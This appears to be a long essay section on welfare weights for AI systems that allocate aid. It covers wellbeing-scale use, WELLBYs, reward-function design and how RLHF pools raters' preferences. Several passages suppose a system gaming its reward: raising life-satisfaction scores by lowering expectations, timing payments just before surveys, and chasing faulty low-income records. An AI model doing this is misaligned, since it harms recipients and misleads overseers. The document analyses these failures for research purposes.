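Correcting for differences in how people use the scale barely changed how life satisfaction related to income, marriage, unemployment and other characteristics. The correction mattered more for anxiety, because people's use of the scale varied more near the average anxiety score than near the average life satisfaction score. Estimated inequality in wellbeing fell by more than half, but about four-fifths of that fall came from removing random errors.

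In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two wellbeing researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, both rated the paper under review 95 out of 100. Kaiser considers the small effect on life satisfaction its most important result, and good news for the field if it holds up. He wants to see the method tested in other countries and in traditional surveys, and compared with the existing statistical correction. Prati's main concern is that a large survey might have room for only two or three calibration questions, and nobody yet knows how well the correction works with so few. The paper's authors postponed a detailed reply until they finish a revision with new data, but said they would consider the number of questions.

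These results are more useful for comparing groups than individuals. Age, income, education and similar characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% of the variation in stretches, so most of the variation should average out in large groups. At η = 1, C adds 1.75 times as much welfare as A, so A would match or overtake C only if people like R stretched the scale at least 1.75 times as much as people like P. Richer Americans had slightly larger stretches. If that pattern continued across the hundredfold income gap between P and R, R's stretch would be about 0.23 higher, which isn't enough. But an American sample is poor evidence about how someone on $1,000 a year in another culture uses the scale.

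An AI system that compared one user's answers with another's couldn't rely on averaging to reduce errors. Benjamin and colleagues used 18 calibration questions, but their estimates of how widely each person spreads their answers across the scale were still too noisy to correct individual scores. They recommend correcting averages and other group statistics instead.

### Unequal steps

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, with gaps that matched how they had understood the scale in a life satisfaction question. They then scored how uneven each person's spacing was, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for a scale on which the whole range of wellbeing lies between two neighbouring numbers. The average score was 0.17, and very few people scored above 0.5. About 36% said they had wanted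 equal steps.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, most of them about wellbeing, and calculated how uneven the scale would have to be for each estimate to change sign. At an unevenness of up to 0.2, about a quarter of the wellbeing estimates could change sign. Most of these were imprecise or were for control variables. Almost none of the results that the papers emphasised and that were statistically significant at the 5% level could change sign within that range.

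The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. If the steps between happiness scores are equal, someone in the American Gallup data on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps have an unevenness of up to 0.2, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000.

The signs show that money helps both P and R, but a system that can fund only one project needs these relative sizes to determine whom the money would help more. Using the slope from the previous section, 0.3 points for each doubling of income, A would raise P's score by 0.15 and C would raise R's by 0.25. Suppose these are averages that arise because 15% of people like P move from 4 to 5 and 25% of people like R move from 7 to 8. A then adds more welfare than C if moving from 4 to 5 adds at least 1.75 times as much welfare as moving from 7 to 8.

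A scale can meet that condition with an unevenness of only 0.04 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, if nearly all the distortion is in those two steps. If every step is instead 17% smaller than the one below it, the unevenness is 0.17, which is the average they found. So an ordinary amount of unevenness could reverse the ranking of A and C.

It would do so only if most people's steps were uneven in the same direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur find no common pattern, which suggests that much of the unevenness cancels out across people. But some may remain. When they compared people's average height at each point of a 0-to-10 height scale, the gaps between points still had an unevenness of 0.14, though part of that may be noise from answers that few people chose.

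Uneven steps also affect the estimates of η. If the upper steps are smaller than the lower ones, welfare levels off faster than the scores do, so η is higher than the surveys suggest, and if they are larger, it is lower. The economist Andrew Oswald raised this problem in 2008, although his evidence suggested that people use scales almost evenly.

### Bond and Lang's challenge

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that almost any finding from happiness surveys can be reversed by changing the spacing between answers while keeping their order. Suppose the two people in one group both answer 5, while the two in another answer 3 and 6. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the step from 5 to 6 is four times as large as the others, the 6 should count as 9, and the second group's average rises to 6. Researchers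 can't tell from the answers alone which spacing is right.

Some findings hold however the points on the scale are spaced. If the second group had answered 3 and 5, no change in spacing could have put it ahead, because the first group would have at least as many people above every point on the scale. Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik worked out the general version of this test, and about 40% of the wellbeing estimates that Kaiser and Lepinteur replicated pass it. For the rest, they reply that reversing a result often takes a scale far more uneven than the ones people use.

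To get around the problem, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use response times, because people tend to answer faster when their feelings are further from the boundary between two answers. Other economists compare medians, which depend only on the order of the answers. Medians don't help much with allocation, though, because a utilitarian has to add up gains, and medians don't show how much anyone gained.

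The same objection applies to survey scales economists use for other purposes. Changing the spacing between answers could reverse 41% of the wellbeing estimates in five leading economics journals, compared with 56% of those about attitudes to risk and 58% of those about trust. Bond and Lang are right that the order of people's answers doesn't settle which group has the higher average. The evidence on how people use the scales is a fairly good reply to their objection on whether money helps, but a much weaker one on whether it helps P more than R.

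### Getting used to hardship

Sen's objection to happiness data applies even if everyone uses the scale the same way. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he described beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering so they can carry on. If P answers 6 out of 10 for this reason, P may be honestly reporting how they feel.

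P might also answer 6 because P has never seen a comfortable life and imagines a 10 as a quite modest one. This is a difference in how P uses the scale, so calibration questions might detect it. But they can't show whether real contentment in poverty means that P's life is going well. Theories of welfare disagree about that, so a designer who uses life satisfaction scores has to take a side.

Adaptation can also hide gains. After a major life change, people's scores often return part of the way to their old level. They may have got used to the change or started to use the scale differently. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an invented example. A programme raises people's scores from 5 to 5.5, but they later say that their old 5 was really a 3. By their new standard, they gained 2.5 points instead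 of half a point. Asking people to re-rate their past is a sensible check, but they may misremember it, or exaggerate how bad it was because they expect the programme to have helped.

Following the same people over time doesn't remove the problem. When Benjamin and colleagues repeated their calibration questions after about seven weeks, 55% of the variation in shifts and 89% of the variation in stretches had persisted. Studying changes in each person's score removes only the constant part of the shift, and the stretch still distorts the apparent size of each change. Randomised trials have a similar weakness, because if cash payments raise recipients' standards for a good life, their scores will rise by less than their wellbeing.

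### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

Some governments and charities already add up happiness scores, using a unit called the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY). One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. The lower end of its range is based on the value the government puts on a year of healthy life, and the upper end on estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The British government published its guidance in 2021, and Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records the Chancellor telling Parliament that her new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing.

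If each doubling of income adds 0.3 points, one year of gains is worth 0.15 WELLBYs under A, 0.18 under B and 0.25 under C. In money, the gains are worth about £1,900 under A and £3,300 under C. The WELLBY is utilitarian because a one-point gain has the same value whoever receives it. Here it gives the same ranking as η = 1 and depends on the same assumptions about scale use and equal steps.

According to The Unjournal's *Wellbeing Pivotal Questions* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, uses WELLBYs as its main measure. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, uses them alongside health measures, while GiveWell has explored them without fully adopting them. The Happier Lives Institute and GiveWell disagree about how treating depression compares with distributing malaria nets. Differences in method create a 16-fold range in cost-effectiveness estimates.

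Bed nets mainly save lives, whereas therapy mainly improves them, so comparing the two requires a neutral point, the happiness score below which life counts as bad for the person living it. Dupret and Plant (2026) set out the usual way to calculate the value of saving a life in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*. For each extra year of life, an analyst subtracts the neutral point from the person's expected score, then adds up the results. A fuller version also discounts future years and includes the grief that others are spared.

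Suppose a clinic could give P another 30 years at 4 out of 10, or R another 30 years at 7. Without discounting or grief, the values in WELLBYs are:

| Neutral point | 30 years for P | 30 years for R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 103 | 193 |
| 2 | 60 | 150 |
| 5 | −30 | 60 |

If the neutral point is 5, saving P's life counts as a harm. So does saving anyone else who scores below 5, as many people around the world do, and Dupret and Plant therefore think 5 is arguably too high. They also think 0 is arguably too low, because then no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. R's life is worth more than P's in every row, and many people would reject that result wherever the neutral point is. A designer could avoid it by giving each year of life the same value for everyone, but would then no longer be maximising total welfare.

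Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The lowest comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who were asked where on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. In a British pilot survey, respondents on average placed the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, and the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. The British guidance cites a value of 2, from an unpublished study of 75 people. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the wording of the questions, so averaging the estimates mixes answers to different questions.

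The right question for locating the neutral point may depend on what welfare is. Dupret and Plant suggest that a hedonist could put the neutral point at 5 on a happiness scale, if 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks welfare is life satisfaction could let people decide when life is worth continuing. Dupret and Plant recommend that analysts show how their results change with different neutral points.

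The neutral point can also affect the choice between A, B and C if a prioritarian uses it as the zero of welfare. If P's score is 4 and R's is 7, a neutral point of 0.56 makes the logarithmic formula give a unit of welfare for P 1.9 times as much weight as one for R. A neutral point of 2 raises that ratio to 2.5. With a neutral point of 5, P's welfare is negative, so the formula is undefined.

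## Writing welfare weights into a reward function

A designer who has chosen a moral view and a value of η still has to turn them into a number that a machine can maximise. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and improves its policy, the rule for what to do in each situation. The designer has to decide whose welfare the reward includes, which measure represents it, how to transform that measure, and over what period to add it up.

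### Whose welfare, and by what measure

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) write the general objective as the population average of each person's utility multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. Setting every weight to 1 is also a choice. They point out that an ordinary classifier, trained to maximise accuracy, fits the same formula because every correct prediction counts equally, whoever it concerns. In their example, a school trains a model to predict which students will pass a final exam if they get extra help. Selecting students by that prediction maximises the number of passes but ignores how much each student would gain from passing.

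The weights can also depend on a person's relationship to the AI. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an AI weight each being's wellbeing by that being's "connectedness" to the AI, roughly how much of the AI's own identity the being carries, and then add up the results. If everyone's connectedness is 1, the AI is a utilitarian, and if only the running AI has any, it is an egoist. Hendrycks favours something in between, and argues that long shared histories could make human flourishing part of an AI's own interest. This might protect R, who talks to the AI every day. But P has never used it and would presumably have a weight close to zero, so the formula seems unsuitable for an aid budget.

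Any measure of welfare may become less accurate once a system starts to maximise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) applies this law to GDP per head and reported life satisfaction, which it calls imperfect proxies for human flourishing. A system rewarded for P's life satisfaction score could raise the score by lowering P's expectations. If it were rewarded for measured consumption instead, it could get P to buy meals that P now cooks at home.

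Welfare weights also depend on the period over which consumption is measured. Suppose a farmer consumes $50 a month in the half-year before the harvest and $117 a month in the half-year after it. On yearly data, the farmer looks the same as P. On monthly data, at η = 1, a dollar before the harvest is worth 2.3 times as much as a dollar after it, so a reward function that uses monthly data favors paying the farmer before the harvest. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards. If each step is a month and the discount factor is 0.99, a gain ten years away counts for 30% of the same gain today. Engineers often choose this factor to make training easier, but it also gives less weight to the welfare of people who will benefit later.

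### The three views as formulas

Let *c*ᵢ be person *i*'s consumption over the chosen period, *u* the function that converts consumption into welfare, *g* the prioritarian transform, and θ a sufficiency threshold expressed in units of consumption.

| View | Reward | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Σ u(cᵢ) | η |
| Prioritarian | Σ g(u(cᵢ)) | η, and either γ with a zero for welfare or λ with a unit of welfare |
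| Sufficientarian, counting people | −(number of people with cᵢ < θ) | θ |
| Sufficientarian, adding shortfalls | −Σ [u(θ) − u(cᵢ)] over everyone below θ | η and θ |

All four also need a forecast of what people would consume under each option, though for a headcount the forecast only has to show whether each person would be above or below the threshold.

The two sufficientarian formulas give no value to gains above the threshold. A designer may want those gains to count, but never to outweigh a gain below it. The designer can approximate this by multiplying the penalty for shortfall by a large number and then adding total welfare above the threshold. But however large the multiplier, a big enough gain above the threshold will outweigh a small enough one below it.

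Giving each person's dollars a fixed weight is simpler, but it can shift neglect from one group to another. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery company whose system learns to neglect some neighbourhoods. When the engineers raise the weights on those neighbourhoods, the system neglects others.

Sometimes no fixed weights will select the option the designer wants. Suppose a system can give two people welfare of 9 and 1, 1 and 9, or 4 and 4. If the designer ranks these options by the sum of the logarithms of welfare, which gives the same ranking as the product, the equal split is best, with a product of 16 against 9. But under any fixed weights, at least one of the unequal options has a larger weighted sum than the equal split. To select the equal split, each person's weight has to fall as their welfare rises.

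### Rewards one step at a time

Suppose P and a neighbour each live on $1,000 a year, and the system makes one grant of $400 in March and another in September. At η = 1, the March grant adds 0.336 units of welfare. The September grant adds another 0.336 if it goes to the person who didn't receive the first, but only 0.251 if it goes to the same person again. Its value therefore depends on who received the March grant, and a reward based on the September grant alone can't reflect that.

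This undermines the standard methods of reinforcement learning, which value a situation without regard to how the system got there. Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that buys desserts for a household. The AI has to remember whose favourite it bought last week in order to treat everyone fairly.

The remedy is to keep a running total for each person and to make each reward equal to the increase in the objective:

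F(total so far + new gain) − F(total so far)

If both grants go to P, the rewards are 0.336 and 0.251, which add up to the welfare gain from $1,000 to $1,800. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a method that learns from a fixed record of past decisions. Learning this way is useful where trial and error would put people's food at risk.

The running totals make the problem much larger, because a system that serves a thousand people has to track a thousand totals. Fan and colleagues also prove, more generally, that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy for maximising Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of people's utilities. Their algorithm forecasts each person's future gains separately, adds what the person has already received, and chooses the action with the highest combined welfare. In two simulated environments,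 it did better than the best fixed weights.

Much of this research uses the same curves that economists use. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication of an earlier method, describes an objective called α-fairness, which has the same formula as the constant-elasticity curve for income. However, these systems often balance competing goals, such as a car's speed and its passenger's comfort, so a setting that works well for a car is not evidence about the right η for people.

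### Averaging before or after the transform

When outcomes are uncertain, the system can transform each possible outcome and then average the results, or average the outcomes and then transform the average. In the example above, suppose the system tosses a coin to choose between 9 and 1 and 1 and 9. Each person expects 5, so averaging first gives the toss a score of 25, which is higher than the equal split's 16. Transforming first gives the toss a score of only 9, because both possible outcomes score 9, so the equal split ranks higher. Kim and colleagues use a case with the same three scores to show that the two orders lead to different policies.

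Fan and colleagues transform first, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time the system runs. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, average first, because they consider repeated allocations, in which each person's long-run average comes close to their expected benefit. People who miss out in any one round get zero, which would make some welfare functions useless for comparing policies if transformed round by round. This reasoning holds for a weekly tutoring slot, but not for a single grant that determines whether P eats this year.

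A reward function should normally convert money to welfare before averaging, because people live on what they actually receive. Suppose two people on $1,000 a year could either toss a coin for $800 or get $390 each. At η = 1, the toss adds a total of 0.588 units of welfare and the equal grants add 0.659. If the reward function averaged the money first, it would treat each person in the toss as having received $400 and score the toss at 0.673, higher than the equal grants.

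Whether to apply the prioritarian transform *g* before or after averaging is the moral question that divided Parfit from Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Kim and colleagues' framework allows either answer, because a designer can put *u* inside the average and *g* outside it, or put both inside.

Applying a transform outside the average also makes learning harder. With a logarithm, the weight on each person's gains is one divided by that person's average. Suppose the true average is 10, but a small sample is equally likely to give 5 or 15. The estimated weight is then either 0.2 or 0.067, which averages 0.133 instead of the correct 0.1. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this kind of bias can greatly increase the data a system needs, and gives a method that avoids the increase. With that method, halving the error takes about four times as much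 data, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Very low incomes, very high ones and thresholds

The logarithm falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At η = 1, raising someone from $1 to $1.50 a year counts as much as raising M from $20,000 to $30,000, and at η = 2 it counts 20,000 times as much. Nobody lives on $1 a year, but a faulty survey may contain records of people who appear to. A system that searches for the highest reward will tend to find such records and send money to the people listed in them.

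Designers can prevent this by adding a constant to everyone's consumption before taking logarithms, but that also changes the weights on accurate records. With a constant of $300, option C adds 2.19 times as much welfare as option A, compared with 1.75 times without it. The constant makes P look less poor and barely affects R. A designer could instead use the logarithm above a minimum, such as $300, and a straight line below it. The value of an extra dollar then stops rising once consumption falls to the minimum, and P's weight doesn't change.

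The curve also determines whether welfare has a ceiling. At η = 1, welfare rises without limit as consumption grows. At η = 2, it has a ceiling so low that unlimited wealth for R would add only as much welfare as about $10 a year for P. Growiec and Prettner show that this can greatly affect what risk of human extinction a planner should accept in return for faster growth from AI. If welfare has a ceiling, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop the technology at all. If it has none, enough growth can outweigh the expected loss.

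A reward for getting people over a threshold has a different weakness. Suppose the threshold is $1,095 and the budget is $10,000. The system can lift 1,000 people who live on $1,085 over the threshold, or 105 people like P, so it will choose the first group. It might also learn to pay them just before the survey. And because the first $94 given to P earns no reward, a system that experiments with small payments to people like P would get no signal that they help. Rewarding reductions in the total shortfall avoids the jump at the threshold, though a well-timed payment could still distort the survey results.

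### Learning who benefits while allocating

The formulas so far apply to a system that can predict how much each person will gain. Pardeshi and colleagues study a system that has to learn this from experience. In each round it distributes a fixed number of identical items, such as visits from a health worker, and observes how much the recipients benefit. It starts with optimistic estimates of everyone's benefit, sets each person's probability of getting an item to maximise social welfare under those estimates, and then updates the estimates. The total welfare lost because the system doesn't know the true benefits in advance grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds leads to only about ten times the loss.

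The method works with several families of social welfare functions. The first includes the utilitarian sum, the sum of logarithms and the rule that maximises the lowest welfare, and gives the same rankings as the Atkinson family of prioritarian functions. The second corresponds to the Kolm-Pollak form. The third, the generalised Gini function, weights people by rank, from the largest weight for the worst off to the smallest for the best off, however big the gaps between them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the generalised Gini function.

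These functions can produce surprising allocations. Suppose two patients need a medicine, but only one dose is available each day. A dose adds 9 units of welfare for one patient and 1 unit for the other. A utilitarian system always gives the dose to the patient who gains 9. A system that maximises the lowest expected welfare gives it to that patient only 10% of the time, so that both expect 0.9 units. A system that maximises the sum of the logarithms of expected welfare gives it to each patient half the time, and would do so even if the gains were 900 and 1. The logarithm of a probability times a gain is the logarithm of the probability plus the logarithm of the gain, so the gains add the same amount to the score whatever the system does.

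That result depends on the assumption that a person who gets nothing has zero welfare. This assumption would be badly wrong for P and R, because the system would ignore that R is already rich. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that their method could allow for different starting points. They also warn that people's utilities are hard to observe and open to dispute, and that choosing a welfare function is a value judgement that should involve the people affected. Their experiments are simulations with 50 artificial recipients.

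### Cash grants in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) applies an explicit welfare objective to real households. Its data come from the large Kenyan trial by Dennis Egger and colleagues, in which GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded, gave grants worth $1,871 at PPP. The trial covered 653 villages, and the ones that got grants were chosen at random. Only households with thatched roofs were eligible, so all the recipients were fairly poor. The researchers asked which half of the eligible households a planner should pay if there were money for only half.

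The planner's objective adds up the value of consumption per person, counting every household member. To maximise it, the planner has to know how poor a household would be without the grant and how much the grant would add. Nobody can observe both for the same household. Haushofer and colleagues therefore trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 4,749 households in villages with and without grants. The forests used 16 facts that a welfare office could collect, such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. To avoid overstating how well the method works, the researchers made each household's prediction with a model trained without that household's results.

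The poorest households did not gain the most from the grant. Without a grant, people in the most deprived half consumed 45% less than people in the half with the largest predicted gains. But the grant raised household consumption 64% more in the half with the largest predicted gains than in the most deprived half. Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were already better off and gained more from the same sum, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

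The choice between these groups depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises, which η measures. If a dollar has the same value for everyone (η = 0), only 26% of the households that the planner should pay are in the most deprived half. The share is 43% at η = 1, 53% at η = 2 and 64% at η = 4. A random draw would give 50%, slightly more than the planner's share at η = 1.

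Some of the predicted consumption figures were negative and had no logarithm, so for these calculations the researchers shifted all the figures up until the lowest was $200. Their preferred objective avoids the problem by using an exponential curve, −e^(−*ay*), where *y* is consumption per person and *a* sets the strength of the priority for the poor. On this curve η equals *a* times *y*, so it rises with consumption. At *a* = 0.001, η is 1 for someone on P's income and 100 for someone on R's. The curve is reasonable for comparing neighbours in rural Kenya, but it would make a dollar to P worth about 10⁴³ times as much as a dollar to R.

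The 2022 working paper concluded that paying only the most deprived was generally unattractive even to a highly redistributive planner. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), makes an exception for planners with "extremely redistributive" preferences. At *a* = 0.015, 96% of the households that the planner would pay are in the most deprived half, but that value of *a* implies an η of 15 for someone on $1,000 a year. The main conclusion therefore holds for any η that the evidence supports, at least for consumption in these villages.

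The conflict between helping the most deprived households and helping those that gain most is less certain on other measures. In the working paper, Haushofer and colleagues found that the most deprived half gained as much on an index of food security, which covers things like skipped meals, as the half with the largest predicted gains. They think this index behaves like a measure of food per person, so a fixed grant appears to have a smaller effect in a large household. When they looked at total household food consumption instead, they found the conflict again.

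The prediction method also mattered. Ordinary linear regression, which many programmes use to select recipients, predicted gains more than twice as large as the actual gains for the households it selected. Choosing the highest predictions tends to select the largest overestimates, and a system that maximises an estimated reward has the same problem.

Haushofer and colleagues also caution that giving money to the people who use it most productively can deepen existing inequality. Widows and households with few working-age adults tended to gain less. They resemble the disabled person in Sen's example, who receives less under a utilitarian division because money does less for that person. A designer who thinks this is unfair could increase the priority weight, or fund something that helps these households more than a single grant does.

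### Uncertainty about the weights

A designer who doesn't know η might average over the possible values, but the result depends on the unit. Suppose η is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so a dollar to P is worth either 100 or 10,000 times as much as a dollar to R. If R's dollar is the unit, P's dollar is worth 5,050 on average. If P's dollar is the unit, R's is worth either 1/100 or 1/10,000, which averages to 0.00505 and makes P's dollar worth only 198 times as much as R's. If M's dollar is the unit, P's average is 1,750 times R's.

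The choice of unit can change which project the system funds, even when the evidence and the moral view stay the same. Suppose there is a 60% chance that η is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 2. If P's dollar is the unit, option C has a higher expected value than option A, 354 to 316. If R's dollar is the unit, A's expected value is about 22 times C's.

Each value of η comes with its own scale of welfare, and the formula doesn't specify how the scales compare. This is the same problem as comparing P with R, but between two theories of how money affects welfare. An analyst who is confident about what a dollar does for R, and unsure only about P, has some reason to use R's dollar as the unit, while one who is confident about P has some reason to use P's.

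A designer can avoid the dependence on units by averaging the logarithms of the weights. The result is 1,000 whichever dollar is the unit, the same as if η were known to be 1.5. But using this average no longer maximises expected welfare on any of the scales, so the designer would need a separate argument for it.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that uncertainty should be part of the objective itself. Ethicists have proved that certain strong moral intuitions cannot all be satisfied by any formal definition of what is good for a population. Eckersley concludes that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He turns the impossibility theorems into uncertainty theorems, which set a minimum on how unsure a system must be about which outcomes are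 better in order to avoid the conflict between these intuitions.

This is a good reason not to give a system a single value of η and let it act on tiny differences in the total. But an uncertain system still has to do something. If it averages over objectives, the designer has to choose a unit, and that choice can decide between A and C. If it acts only when all the plausible objectives agree, it can't choose between A and C, so the designer has to add a rule for such cases, and that rule will decide who gets the money.

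## What happens when the weights are learned from human feedback

Developers who can't settle on a formula for weighing people's welfare can try to learn one from human judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters only have to pick the better of two outputs, but developers still have to combine many people's choices into one score. How they combine them gives some people's preferences more influence than others'.

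### One reward from many raters

In standard RLHF, a rater reads a prompt with two responses from a language model and chooses one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

probability of choosing x over y = 1/(1 + e^(−[r(x) − r(y)]))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time. The developers pick the scores that make the observed choices most likely. They then train the language model to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

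A single choice shows which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, the model infers the strength of a preference from its frequency, so a response that wins more often is scored further above the alternative. When a pair has only one label, the neural network estimates the strength from similar pairs. Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair, which discards the evidence of how divided the raters were.

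The reward model has one score for each response, so it treats disagreement between raters as random error around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when raters want different things, fitting the model combines their preferences. With unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, the model ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, a voting rule called the Borda count.

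Suppose three of five raters rank three responses in the order v, w, z, and the other two rank them w, z, v. Then v beats w 60% of the time. But if developers compare every pair equally often, v wins 60% of its comparisons and w wins 70%, because everyone prefers w to z. The reward model therefore scores w above v, but would score v above w if z were left out. This breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Real reward models can do worse, because they use the same parameters to score every response. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can score one response above another that every rater prefers.

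### Choice noise as a unit of welfare

Pooling compares people even though it counts every label equally. To see how, we have to give each rater their own utility. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater's choice as the rater's utility for each response plus random noise, and the pooled choice rate as an unweighted average over raters. Multiplying a rater's utilities and noise by ten would change none of their choices. We can therefore learn from choices only how large a rater's preference is relative to the randomness of their own choosing, so that randomness becomes the unit for measuring their preferences.

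If we measure the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses, a person who reliably picks tea over coffee has a stronger measured preference than a parent who wavers between two hospitals for a sick child. If we add these measured preferences up across people, we assume that one unit of noise in their choices is worth the same amount of welfare to everybody.

Now suppose four people rate two replies from a system that advises on the budget. Reply x recommends option A and reply y recommends option C. P prefers x by 3 units, and three people like R prefer y by 0.8 units each. The sum favours x, by 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. But P chooses x 95% of the time, and each of the others chooses it 31% of the time, so the pooled choice rate for x is

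(0.953 + 3 × 0.310)/4 = 0.471

With a win rate of 47%, x scores 0.12 below y, so the learned reward favours y, the reply that recommends the rich person's project. A stronger preference from P wouldn't change this, because even if P preferred x by 300 units and chose it every time, the pooled rate would be only 48%.

Training can magnify a small gap like this. Suppose the language model initially gives the two replies equally often. With a strong penalty for changing its behaviour, it might give x 47% of the time after training, but with a penalty one-twentieth as strong, it would give x only 9% of the time.

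Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain why strong preferences lose influence. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, pooled RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's utilities in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. Someone who chooses an option 95% of the time has a variance of 0.045, compared with 0.214 for someone who chooses it 31% of the time. The raters who are most certain, perhaps because they have the most at stake, get the least weight. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and the other 30% oppose it, and the learned reward favours the option however much it hurts the 30%.

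A better way of fitting the same pooled data couldn't reliably fix this, because four raters who all preferred y by 0.12 units would also produce a pooled rate of 47%, and y would then have the higher total. Halpern and colleagues show that this problem arises in general, even with only two responses. Paul Gölz and colleagues have bounded the loss when all raters' utilities lie on one scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds what pooled RLHF achieves by a factor that grows at least in proportion to how consistently people choose. No method that gets a single comparison from each rater can reduce that growth by more than about half. Consistency increases the loss because inconsistent choices are the only evidence of how strongly anyone feels.

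### Who does the rating

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled RLHF to a lottery over raters. For each question, the lottery picks a rater at random, with probability equal to their share of the labels, and does what that rater would choose. Pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as this lottery would if people's utilities depend linearly on known features of the options and the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Someone who supplies 500 labels therefore counts as much as ten people who supply 50 each. This means developers set welfare weights, intentionally or not, when they recruit raters.

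P is unlikely to be recruited. Rating requires a computer or phone, a reliable connection, free time and literacy in the language of the responses, and few people who live on $2.70 a day have all four. If P drops out, the pooled rate for x falls from 47% to 31%. If P stays but reads the responses in a second language, P's choices may become twice as noisy, which would reduce P's measured preference for x from 3 units to 1.5. Even the sum would then favour y, by 0.9.

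The missing raters would matter less if those who remained were judging impartially. Developers often ask which response is better, not which one benefits the rater, and people like R may well answer that the money should go to P. The labels then record moral opinions, which are worth learning from, but a weighted sum of opinions about P doesn't measure P's welfare. Raters who have never lived on $1,000 a year may misjudge what $400 would do. The same data set can also include both impartial and self-interested answers, and the labels don't distinguish between them.

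### Repairs and the comparisons they assume

Most fixes need more than one anonymous choice per person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. A utilitarian is indifferent, while someone who values equality prefers the first. A single comparison from each rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposite preferences. Two comparisons from each rater can be enough, under some assumptions about the structure of their preferences, and response times may also help.

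*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from the result that a single reward can't represent groups with different preferences. It estimates a reward for each group, then trains one language model to maximize the lowest group's expected reward. This applies the maximin rule to rewards, so it requires comparing reward levels between groups, which their choices don't reveal. If each group's less preferred reply scores zero, the rule gives x 21% of the time in the example, because P and each of the others then expect a reward of 0.63. Adding 3 to the other group's rewards changes none of their choices, but the rule then gives x every time.

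The evidence on grouping raters is mixed. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF From Preference Averaging*, fitted separate reward models to three groups of raters, who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Compared with a single pooled model, this raised accuracy in predicting choices from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best and worst served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the study used 60 simulated raters and 20 prompts, and the pooled model was a weak baseline because its predictions were worse than chance. Aouad and colleagues tested the grouping algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF* on simulated raters. Using two groups estimated average utility better than pooling did, but the estimate got worse with three or five groups.

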